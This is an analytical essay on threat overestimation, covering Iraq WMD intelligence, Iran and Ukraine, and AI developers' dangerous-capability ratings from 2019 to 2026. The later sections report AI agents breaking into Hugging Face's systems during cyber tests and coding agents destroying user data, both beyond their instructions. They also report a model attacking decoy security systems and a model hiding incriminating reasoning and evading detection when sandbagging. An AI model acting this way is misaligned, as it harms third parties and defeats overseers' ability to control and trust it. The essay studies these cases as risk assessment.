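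Lord Butler's review of British intelligence, published in July 2004, also found that over-reaction to previous errors had influenced assessments. It warned that worst-case estimates could lose their caveats and become the prevailing wisdom. Butler's team questioned different people, so its finding usefully supports the American one. It is less informative that the British and other services made the same mistake about Iraq, because they shared reports and even analysis with the Americans, often without naming the sources.

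### Careless work and the case for lower confidence

Some of the mistakes had little to do with 1991. The aluminium tubes could also have been meant for ordinary rockets. The army's National Ground Intelligence Center advised that they were too finely made for that use, but its rocket analysts did not know the specifications of the Iraqi rocket in question or of comparable American ones. Satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites more than doubled from 2001 to 2002, and analysts who did not know this seem to have mistaken some of the increase in pictures for an increase in activity. Chemical weapons specialists had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Then an informant known as Curveball, later exposed as a fabricator, described mobile germ laboratories. The specialists reasoned that if Iraq was hiding biological weapons, it was probably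 hiding chemical ones too.

Nearly all these mistakes made the threat look larger, which is one of Kaufmann's signs of threat inflation. Almost the only thing the agencies got right was that some Iraqi missiles exceeded the range allowed by the United Nations. The mistakes followed this pattern because analysts shared a belief that Iraq had weapons. They accepted evidence that fitted this belief and looked for faults in evidence that did not. To that extent, the agencies overcorrected through poor method.

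The political scientist Robert Jervis doubted that better methods would have produced the right answer. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), he argued that the evidence made it more plausible that Saddam had weapons of mass destruction than that he did not. In his view, careful analysts should have reached the same conclusion, but with less confidence.

To illustrate his point, suppose that Iraq's history alone justified an 80% chance that it had kept some weapons, or odds of 4 to 1. If analysts think their new reports are five times as likely if Iraq has weapons as if it has none, the odds rise to 20 to 1, or 95%. If the reports are worthless, the chance stays at 80%. If analysts also recognise that ten years of searching should have produced something better, and judge that failure half as likely if Iraq has weapons as if it has none, the odds fall to 2 to 1, or 67%. All three figures make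 weapons probable, but 95% conveys more certainty than the evidence supported.

The commissioners largely agreed with Jervis. They wrote that paying attention to Iraqi politics would probably not have changed the agencies' conclusion. They said an estimate that rested openly on Saddam's past conduct would still have been wrong, but "far more defensible". An official who followed Cheney's rule would have acted at either 67% or 95%, but members of Congress, who voted on the war in October 2002, had reason to care about the difference.

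Jervis's argument is stronger for October 2002 than for March 2003. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. According to the Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence*, they reported before the invasion that they had found no evidence of stockpiles or revived programmes, though they could not account for some of Iraq's old weapons. If two rounds of searches each halve the odds in the example, the chance falls from 67% to 33%. Butler's review expressed surprise that neither the intelligence services nor the policymakers re-examined their evidence as the inspectors kept finding nothing.

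### Pressure from policymakers

The WMD Commission found no evidence that analysts had changed a judgement under political pressure. Every analyst it questioned denied doing so, and the CIA's ombudsman had reached the same conclusion after confidential interviews. The Senate intelligence committee's July 2004 report also found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgements about Iraq's weapons. Three Democratic senators disagreed, saying that officials had pressed analysts by repeatedly asking them to revise their work.

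These findings cover only the performance of the intelligence agencies, because the White House had limited the commission to that subject. The Nation's *WMD Commission Stonewalls* pointed to a footnote in which the commissioners acknowledged that how policymakers used the intelligence was a separate issue. Colby and Baker (2014), in *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*, defend the commission's independence. They report that Silberman threatened to resign unless members could see the president's daily intelligence briefs, and that he won. Baker had been the commission's general counsel, so he was not a neutral witness. Even if the commission was fully independent, its charter kept it from examining how policymakers used the intelligence.

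Ellen Laipson, vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council until 2002, thought the commission had also set too narrow a test. In the Arms Control Association's *The Robb-Silberman Report, Intelligence, and Nonproliferation*, she argued that it should have considered more than whether anyone had changed a text under pressure. Agencies reward analysts for working well with officials, and these officials openly disdained views that differed from their own.

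The commission's own interviews give her some support. Analysts from the Department of Energy said nobody had pressed them, but one added that the department "did not want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme. Other analysts said they had leaned towards worst-case analysis because American troops would soon have to face whatever weapons Iraq had. A commander deciding whether to issue protective suits needs that kind of analysis. But in the estimate it inflated the threat, without anyone having to order it, because the estimate did not disclose the approach and readers could easily mistake the worst case for the most likely one.

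Paul Pillar, the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia from 2000 to 2005, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006 that the administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made, and that analysts knew which conclusions it would welcome. The officer in that post told the commission about a "zeitgeist" of official concern with Iraq's weapons, but said he did not see how analysts could have reached a different conclusion from the intelligence they had. On this evidence, the political climate did more to discourage analysts from reconsidering their original belief than to create it.

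Jervis tested the political explanation by comparison. Foreign intelligence services whose governments opposed the war also believed that Iraq had some of these weapons, and American analysts had held much the same view under President Clinton. Officials pressed hardest for evidence of an alliance between Iraq and al-Qaeda, and the CIA's analysts mostly resisted that pressure. These comparisons make it unlikely that the Bush administration caused the agencies' basic error.

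Politics had more effect on what the public heard. In May 2002 the White House asked the National Intelligence Council for an unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons, months before anyone began the classified estimate. When the drafters later tried to make the two agree, they left phrases such as "we assess" out of the public version of the estimate's key judgements. In June 2008 the Senate committee reported that statements in official speeches about chemical and biological weapons broadly matched the estimates. Statements about a nuclear programme generally did too, but left out serious disagreements among the agencies. The committee found that the intelligence did not support claims that Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners, or that Saddam was ready to give weapons to terrorists. These findings support part of Kaufmann's argument that the administration manipulated the public debate, although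 the agencies had supplied the central false claim in good faith.

### Saddam's own conduct

The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam wanted relief from sanctions but also wanted to look strong at home and abroad. He destroyed his stockpiles after the Gulf War but kept obstructing the inspectors. Only a few advisers knew about some of his decisions, so even a well-placed spy might have missed them.

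Hardly anyone who saw the same intelligence reached the right answer, which suggests that Saddam's behaviour would have misled even a careful assessor. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, the Department of Energy thought the aluminium tubes unsuitable for centrifuges, and the Air Force disagreed with the estimate about the purpose of Iraq's drones. But none of them dissented from the judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

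The United Nations inspectors were closer to the truth. Laipson writes that the inspection body of the 1990s came to know Iraq better than any member state, and that in the second half of the decade it began to doubt whether any stockpiles remained. American analysts assumed that a United Nations body could not be as tough-minded as they were. But the inspectors had visited the sites and learned how Iraqi officials behaved, so their doubts reflected better evidence as well as a different threshold.

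Saddam's conduct therefore made it reasonable to believe he had weapons, but it does not excuse the agencies for relying on Curveball or for failing to tell readers how little they knew. Overcorrection for 1991 better explains why they dismissed so much contrary evidence.

### Underestimating al-Qaeda's biological work

The WMD Commission also found that the agencies, which overestimated Iraq's weapons, had underestimated al-Qaeda's biological programme. Its *Case Study* of Afghanistan compares what the agencies believed before the invasion of October 2001 with what American forces found there. The programme was "further along" than analysts had thought, with several sites, commercial equipment and trained staff. The agencies had been about right on al-Qaeda's chemical weapons, and right that it had no nuclear device.

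The agencies had missed a serious biological effort, though perhaps not one that was close to a weapon. The commissioners withheld the name of the main agent, but the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* connects their conclusion to letters from Rauf, a scientist who worked on anthrax for al-Qaeda. According to the letters, he could not obtain the disease-causing strain and was short of money. Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's deputy leader, dismissed him in 2000 and then sought help from an allied group in Southeast Asia. The commissioners also had reports that al-Qaeda had isolated the agent, but were unsure how reliable these were.

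Analysts correctly concluded that Osama bin Laden had no nuclear device, but they did so without hard data or a detailed technical study. When he claimed in November 2001 to have one, CIA analysts wrote that there was a real possibility of al-Qaeda developing a crude device, but did not cite their evidence for important parts of the assessment. By May 2002 government experts still had no credible information that al-Qaeda had acquired the material for one.

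The agencies underestimated one biological programme and overestimated another around the same time. A single lowered threshold cannot explain both errors. In both cases, analysts had little evidence and did not say how much they were relying on assumptions.

### What the commission proposed and what the government adopted

The commissioners wanted analysts to test each piece of evidence against more than one hypothesis while forming a judgement. An analyst who considered the tubes this way would have asked both whether they could work in centrifuges and how well they suited rockets. Iraq could be expected to say the tubes were for rockets in either case, so such a statement should have changed the analyst's judgement little.

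The commissioners also wanted groups inside the agencies that were "licensed to be troublesome" and would take contrarian positions of all kinds, "not just ones that take a harder line". They considered arguing only for a harder line a flaw of the Team B exercise. On Iraq, a contrarian group would have had to argue that Saddam had disarmed. Hardly anyone was making that argument, and managers did little to encourage it. After the invasion, one analyst concluded that Curveball had lied. He told the commission that his office director accused him of "making waves" and that he then had to leave his post.

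Rival groups alone are not enough. In 2000, specialists in state weapons programmes thought terrorism specialists were exaggerating al-Qaeda's potential. The two groups used different vocabularies and rarely worked together, so neither learned much from the disagreement. The commissioners called this kind of competition useless and even counterproductive.

Congress had already passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in December 2004. The act created a Director of National Intelligence and required a process for ensuring that the agencies carry out alternative analysis, as well as regular reviews of the quality of their work. Bush endorsed 70 of the commission's 74 recommendations in June 2005, according to Colby and Baker.

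Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the director's office issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, sets the standards for written analysis. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and explain any change from earlier judgements. They must also use a fixed scale when they express likelihood:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
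| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The directive treats confidence separately from likelihood, because an analyst may judge an event likely on little evidence. Under this scale, an analyst who put the chance of Iraqi weapons at 67% would have had to write "likely", and could have added that confidence was low.

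The scale is much better than "could", but it is coarse at low probabilities, where the largest dangers often lie. "Remote" covers both 1% and 5%, although the expected loss from the same harm is five times as great at 5%. *Improving Intelligence Analysis with Decision Science* (Dhami, Mandel and colleagues) judged the reliance on verbal probabilities ineffective and recommended exploring the use of numbers wherever feasible.

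### Tests of the techniques

The best-known method for comparing hypotheses is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks in each cell whether the evidence is consistent with the explanation. The analyst ignores evidence that fits every explanation equally well and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method is meant to counter confirmation bias, the habit of looking only for support for what one already believes.

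ACH can lead analysts to overrate rare threats. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, note that its results can differ from those of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities, when some hypotheses start out much more likely than others. Suppose that 10% of suspected states have a secret programme, and that a certain purchase is three times as common among those that do. An analyst who marks the purchase as inconsistent with innocence will rank the secret programme first. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of a programme is only 25%, because the purchase raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:9.

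Experiments have given ACH little support. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, studied 50 analysts from the same intake. Half had just learned ACH and used it, while the others worked as they liked. Both groups judged which of several fictional tribes a person belonged to, using figures for the size of each tribe and the traits of its members. The researchers could calculate the right answers from these figures. The ACH group was slightly less accurate. Its probabilities were also less coherent, meaning they less often followed basic rules, such as that the probabilities of all the possibilities must add up to 100%.

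A statistical correction did much better. The researchers made each analyst's probabilities coherent and then combined several analysts' judgements, which cut the average error by 61%.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel examined the working notes from the same experiment. The trained analysts skipped some steps of ACH and were less likely than the others to use the tribes' sizes. They found mixed evidence on whether the method reduced confirmation bias. Both papers report on the same 50 people, so their results are not two independent failures of the method.

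ACH also failed to help in Karvetski and Mandel's *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2020), which used reports of varying reliability, closer to the material analysts work with. Martha Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which evidence arrives. An experiment by Paul Lehner and colleagues (2008) found a benefit, but only for participants with no experience of intelligence work.

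Analysts may also suffer less from confirmation bias than the Iraq inquiries suggest. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) found that most of the 62 Dutch military analysts in one of its studies did not show it. Most also did not take proper account of how credible each piece of evidence was. That weakness is closer to what went wrong with Curveball, and a table of hypotheses does little to correct it.

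These are short exercises with artificial evidence, and a method that fails on a numerical puzzle could still help a team notice a possibility. The RAND Corporation's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016) provides some evidence of that. In its small pilot study, reports using such techniques generally considered a wider range of outcomes than other reports. It also found that the agencies did not systematically evaluate the techniques. Considering a wider range of outcomes protects against failures of imagination, but it does not show that the probabilities are right.

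Researchers have since given the techniques to AI systems. *Before the Action* (2026) describes a test in which 15 language models could choose from 12 techniques, including ACH, to generate hypotheses for 988 cases. This too mainly tests whether models find good hypotheses, and a model could do well on it while overstating how likely its hypotheses are.

Training in probability has a better record than ACH. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports on four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies. Forecasters with less than an hour of training were 6 to 11% more accurate than untrained forecasters, as measured by the Brier score. This score is based on the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. Forecasters in the tournaments received feedback on their accuracy, which analysts seldom get.

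Some analysts forecast well when their agency tracks their accuracy. David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian government unit that attached numbers to its judgements. The analysts were very good at telling events that would happen from those that would not. Their main fault was underconfidence, especially on difficult questions and those most important to policy. By contrast, the national security officials Friedman surveyed were mostly overconfident. Part of the difference may be because the Canadian forecasts were reviewed before publication and many concerned fairly predictable matters. A general warning against overconfidence would still have made the Canadian forecasts worse.

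### Iran in 2007

In November 2007 the American agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had stopped its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003, and with moderate confidence that it had not restarted the programme by mid-2007. Two years earlier they had stated with high confidence that Iran was determined to build nuclear weapons. Critics in the United States and Israel accused them of overcorrecting for Iraq.

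The timing fits the accusation, because some of the same offices had produced a notorious false positive on Iraq five years earlier and had since changed their rules for checking sources and considering alternatives. But the agencies also obtained new intelligence about Iran in 2007, and according to press reports at the time, they had a separate team examine whether Iran had planted it. New evidence that passes such a test is a good reason to change a judgement, regardless of the earlier error on Iraq.

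Later findings mostly support the estimate. The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in December 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003 and had continued some activities afterwards. It found no credible signs of them after 2009. The agencies may have overstated how completely the work stopped in 2003, but they were right that the coordinated effort ended then.

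The agencies' presentation was worse than their analysis. In a footnote, they defined a "nuclear weapons program" as work on weapon design and secret uranium enrichment. The definition left out Iran's declared enrichment plant, which was growing and could give Iran much of the knowledge and material needed for a bomb. Readers who saw only the opening sentence could conclude that the danger had passed, although the agencies also said that Iran might be able to produce enough material for a weapon between 2010 and 2015. The drafters had not expected the government to publish their judgements. The presentation misled people about the size of the threat, but it is weak evidence that the analysts had raised their threshold because of Iraq.

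### Ukraine in 2022

The error over Iraq also affected how other governments received American warnings. From the autumn of 2021 the United States told its allies that Russia was preparing a large invasion of Ukraine. Britain agreed, but France and Germany were doubtful until shortly before Russia attacked on 24 February 2022. American and European officials have since said that the memory of Iraq made some European governments reluctant to trust American intelligence. When a State Department spokesman said in early February that Russia was planning a staged video as a pretext for war, a reporter asked for evidence and reminded him of the claims about Iraq's weapons.

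Memories of Iraq are only part of the explanation. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that his country's services had thought invading Ukraine would take a monstrous toll on Russia and that Russia had other options. They were right about the toll but wrong to assume that Vladimir Putin saw it the same way, a mistake Team B called mirror-imaging. Analysts could have made that mistake without the Iraq war. Britain had also been wrong about Iraq but still believed the warnings, perhaps because its services had seen more of the evidence.

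The American agencies were right about Russia's intentions but expected its army to win quickly. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress in March 2022 that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and that this had been a bad assessment. Seven months earlier, the Afghan army had collapsed faster than the agencies forecast. Senator Angus King pointed out that they had overestimated the Afghans' will to fight and then underestimated the Ukrainians'. The second error may not have been an overcorrection for the first, because analysts who compared only the numbers of Russian and Ukrainian tanks, aircraft and missiles would have made the same forecast without thinking about Afghanistan.

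## How AI developers and institutes have judged dangerous capabilities, 2019 to 2026

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program it had trained to predict the next word of a text, but released only a much smaller version. It explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was worried about malicious uses of the full version. This caution did not follow a missed threat, so overcorrection cannot explain it. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported that most academics in the field reacted badly, saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it only to attract media attention.

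OpenAI then released larger versions in May, August and November. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, several outsiders copied all or part of the work during those months, and one announced that he would publish his copy.

When OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That was weak reassurance, because the public had only had the smaller versions until then and the company admitted that it could not know of every threat. A survey gave better evidence that the last release added little to what a propagandist could already do. People rated the credibility of the largest model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down. Researchers had also shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, so the danger was real, but it was small and the delay did little harm.

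### Four models and the evidence about them

By 2025 the leading developers had specified in advance which capabilities they would consider dangerous and what safeguards each would require. Anthropic did this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI did it in its Preparedness Framework. Both companies have used precautionary classification, which means treating a model as having reached a danger threshold because the developer cannot rule out that it has.

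| Model | Developer's judgement | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Cannot rule out the threshold for weapons | Novices' weapons plans scored 63% with the model, 25% without | Every participant made critical errors |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Treated as High in biology | Small gains over models already near the threshold | Little sign that it could help a novice enough |
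| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Treated as High in cybersecurity | First model to pass all three indicator tests | No defenders in the simulated networks |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Cannot rule out Critical in cybersecurity | A few days of internal tests, and expert opinion | Testing still under way |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity | Working attacks on a browser and an operating system through unknown flaws | Few published examples |

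Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which are meant for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed them. Its policy requires these safeguards when a model reaches that level of capability or when the company has not yet shown that the model is far enough below it.

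The most direct test measured uplift, which is how much an AI system increases a person's ability to do something harmful beyond what existing tools allow. Anthropic described the test in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the document that reports the model's safety tests. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group, which had only the internet, scored 25% on average. A group that also had Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, scored 42%, and a group with Opus 4 scored 63%, 2.53 times the control group's score.

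Anthropic had judged that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's uplift was below that figure, but the company thought it too close to rule out the threshold. That was reasonable with such small groups. If the control group had scored 22.5% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been exactly 2.8, and Anthropic gave that group's score a margin of 13 points either way. Anthropic also said that an uplift of five times would mean significant additional risk, but a perfect score would have been only four times the control group's, so no model could have reached that level in this trial.

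The other results were mixed. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated scores below 0.5 as reassuring and scores above 0.8 as a sign of danger. Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.72. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the 27 that would have caused concern. It also beat the expert average on a virology quiz, but the quiz could not help separate safe models from dangerous ones because the previous model, which Anthropic had cleared, had also beaten that average.

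Outsiders could check only part of this. For chemical weapons, Anthropic relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. For nuclear weapons, it relied on tests by the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which gave the company only high-level results. Other developers had published less about uplift. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025), a table of seven companies, shows a reported trial on human participants only for Anthropic.

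Two months after Opus 4, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. The company treated it as "High" in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this. It reasoned that its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and that a series of seemingly minor improvements could together move a model past it.

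The reasoning addresses a real problem, since a developer that compares each model only with the last may never notice small changes adding up to a large one. But it works only if someone knows how far the earlier models were from the threshold, and the tests left that unclear. ChatGPT agent did no better than its predecessors at troubleshooting virology experiments. It was OpenAI's best model at correcting laboratory protocols, but scored below the median expert. Its clearest gain was in searching the scientific literature, where it correctly answered four of ten hard questions chosen by the biosecurity group SecureBio. An earlier model averaged 1.5.

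The threshold concerns novices, and the evidence was weakest for them. Seven outside experts thought the agent would mainly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. They found errors that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months, though they worried about a resourceful novice who persisted. An OpenAI staff member, quoted by Fortune (2025), said it would still have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without strong safeguards.

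In February 2026 OpenAI for the first time treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity. A model at that level would remove the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working on a large scale. OpenAI had studied past attacks that caused severe harm, identified three skills that each had required, and chosen a test for each skill:

- On professional hacking puzzles, the model did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.
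- On finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, a test of consistency, it succeeded 90% of the time, against 87%.
- On multi-step attacks in simulated networks, it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, against 8.

GPT-5.2-Codex had been too inconsistent for OpenAI to rate it High. The improvement on the web test was only about three more successes in 102 attempts. The simulated networks gave better evidence of an advance, though they were tidier than real networks and had no defenders to interrupt an attack.

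OpenAI called strong results on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. If every model with the capability would pass such tests, a failure rules the capability out, but the value of a pass depends on what share of models without it would also pass. Suppose the chance that a model has the capability is 20% before the tests, or odds of 1 to 4. If a quarter of models without the capability would pass, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the chance to 50%. If three-quarters would pass, the ratio is 1.33 and the chance rises only to 25%. A developer could truthfully say it "cannot rule out" the capability in either case.

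Much stronger evidence followed for GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached Critical, the level above High. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

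On 1 September, OpenAI stated in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored perfectly on a test of building attacks from known flaws, but it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore made a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke through the protections of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

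A model without these skills could hardly have produced working attacks by luck, so this evidence has a much higher likelihood ratio than a pass on an indicator test. But the definition requires success against "many" critical systems, and the published examples cover only a few, so experts had to judge how far the results would extend to others.

### Whether "cannot rule out" repeats the error of 2002

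The developers mostly used "cannot rule out" to decide on safeguards, although the phrase sounds like the reversed burden of proof before the Iraq war, when analysts came to require proof that Saddam Hussein did not have weapons. Both companies said they did not know whether their models had the capability, and then explained why they would act as if the models did. They kept the question of how likely the capability was separate from the threshold for action, as an assessor should.

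Developers also set a burden of proof that evidence could meet. Anthropic applied the same kinds of test to Claude Sonnet 4 and concluded that it did not need ASL-3 safeguards. OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High in biology but below High in cybersecurity in the same document. The CIA's nuclear analysts, by contrast, had set a standard for Iraq that almost no evidence could meet.

The response does much less harm than a war and is easier to reverse, though it has drawbacks. Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold, and admitted that they could block some legitimate questions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might stop long-running tasks and work unrelated to cybersecurity.

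Nearly every choice in the tests' design makes a finding of danger more likely. Developers often test versions without safeguards. OpenAI counts a refusal to answer as a success when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and counts a network scenario as passed if the model succeeds once in 16 trials. Anthropic reported the best of five attempts on one of its virology tasks. Kaufmann lists choosing the worst case on one question after another as a sign of threat inflation. Here developers disclose these choices, which serve a purpose because a model that fails even under generous conditions is probably safe. But a success under those conditions is poor evidence of what an ordinary user could achieve.

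The qualifications are easily lost when people repeat the results. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex reached the High threshold, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that it was the first model that "hits 'high'", according to Fortune (2026). The public paper on Iraq's weapons also lost a qualification when the words "we assess" were left out. Some news reports keep the caveat. Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, wrote only that the newest models "might" be able to help terrorists.

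A precautionary rating can also outlast the evidence for it. OpenAI rated GPT-5 High in biology, as it had ChatGPT agent, and again admitted that it lacked definitive evidence. Later models in the series kept the rating. The company still distinguishes suspicion from a finding. It only "treated" the earlier models as High, but wrote that GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a later model with extra training in biology, "met" the threshold. Anthropic called its ASL-3 decision provisional in 2025 but still applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 5 in 2026. By then it was treating its models as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons, though not new ones. The models had improved, which may well justify keeping the safeguards. But if a developer assumes that each model is at least as dangerous as the one before, nobody has a reason to check the original suspicion.

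### A trial in a real laboratory

In the summer of 2025, a few weeks after the Opus 4 decision, researchers began to test the suspicion about biology directly. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They closely resembled the people Anthropic had in mind when it set its threshold. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests.

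The participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and a lesson in using AI models, but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main question was how many would complete three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

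Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to draw firm conclusions from. Even if AI had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would probably not have found a statistically significant difference.

Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are compatible with AI lowering the success rate by about a quarter and with AI more than doubling it. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helps at least a little.

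Other results also point to a modest benefit. Of the people with AI, 69% grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of those without it, and they did so about six days sooner. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. But the models often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

The trial makes it less likely that models of that period gave novices a very large advantage, and in that respect the precautionary ratings of 2025 look more like false positives than they did before. But it does not show that they were false positives, because the interval includes an effect large enough to matter if many people tried, and eight weeks is a short time for someone determined to cause harm. The trial also left out trained people, whom OpenAI's experts had expected to benefit most. It does not confirm the concern behind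 the ratings either, since the main result showed no advantage.

Tests on computers gave very different results from the laboratory trial. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert results. Both findings can be right, because answering a hard question about an experiment is different from carrying one out. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, had already questioned what developers' tests measure, and the laboratory trial gives more reason to question it. In Zhang's tests, the models working alone often beat the novices using them, so people who learn to use the models better could gain more from them.

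The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released several stronger generations. The estimate of 1.4 times for those models is a reasonable starting point for judging newer ones, but it does not measure what the newer ones can do.

### Agents that attacked a real company

The biology tests checked whether a model could help a malicious person. In July 2026, AI agents did serious harm without a malicious user. OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test the agents' skill at cyberattacks when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later described this kind of behaviour as cheating.

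OpenAI had foreseen most of the elements of this incident. It had treated its models as High capability in cybersecurity since February, so it had not underestimated their skill. It also knew that agents could exceed their instructions in ordinary work. Its programming models had sometimes destroyed data when they came across a user's changes, and OpenAI had trained GPT-5.3-Codex to stop doing so. Researchers had long known that an agent may pursue a score in ways its makers never intended. One agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle the same targets for points instead of finishing the race.

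OpenAI had not adequately protected the outside world from its own tests. It had based the three tests behind its High rating on what human attackers had needed in the past. Those tests measured whether a model could attack a network, but not whether it would do so without being asked. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it believed the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the company had a suitable defence but had not used it where the agents were running. OpenAI now lists two pathways to severe cyber harm, misuse by people and unauthorised action by the model itself, and says it must guard against unauthorised action during development as well as after release.

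The incident is more like the failures before September 2001 than an error in measuring a known threat. Officials had imagined a suicide hijacking, but nobody had the job of working out what to do about one.

OpenAI missed a pathway in July, could not rule out the Critical level in early August and declared it in September. That sequence fits overcorrection, but OpenAI had begun rating models as a precaution a year earlier, Astra had played no part in the incident, and the September rating rested on attacks that Astra had carried out in tests. The alarm may have made the company quicker to announce its suspicion, but it cannot explain the browser attack.

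The incident had a clearer effect on how OpenAI works. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and improved the isolation of its systems. It held back some larger training runs for longer, and restarted one on 28 August. It also built a test with decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. Because the test produces such different results for different models, it improves discrimination. Other changes, including a monitor that interrupts Astra when its actions look unauthorised, only lower the threshold for stopping a task, so they will produce more false positives.

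Astra's perfect record with the decoys is less reassuring than it looks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to do badly on purpose, it could avoid detection. If a model can hide what it would do, good behaviour in a test has a likelihood ratio closer to 1, which makes it weaker evidence that the model is safe. Team B reasoned similarly about Soviet submarine detectors, but it only assumed that the detectors were hidden. OpenAI measured Astra's ability to hide, although mostly when testers had told it to. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke security rules less often than the earlier model.

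### The dispute over whether AI risk is inflated

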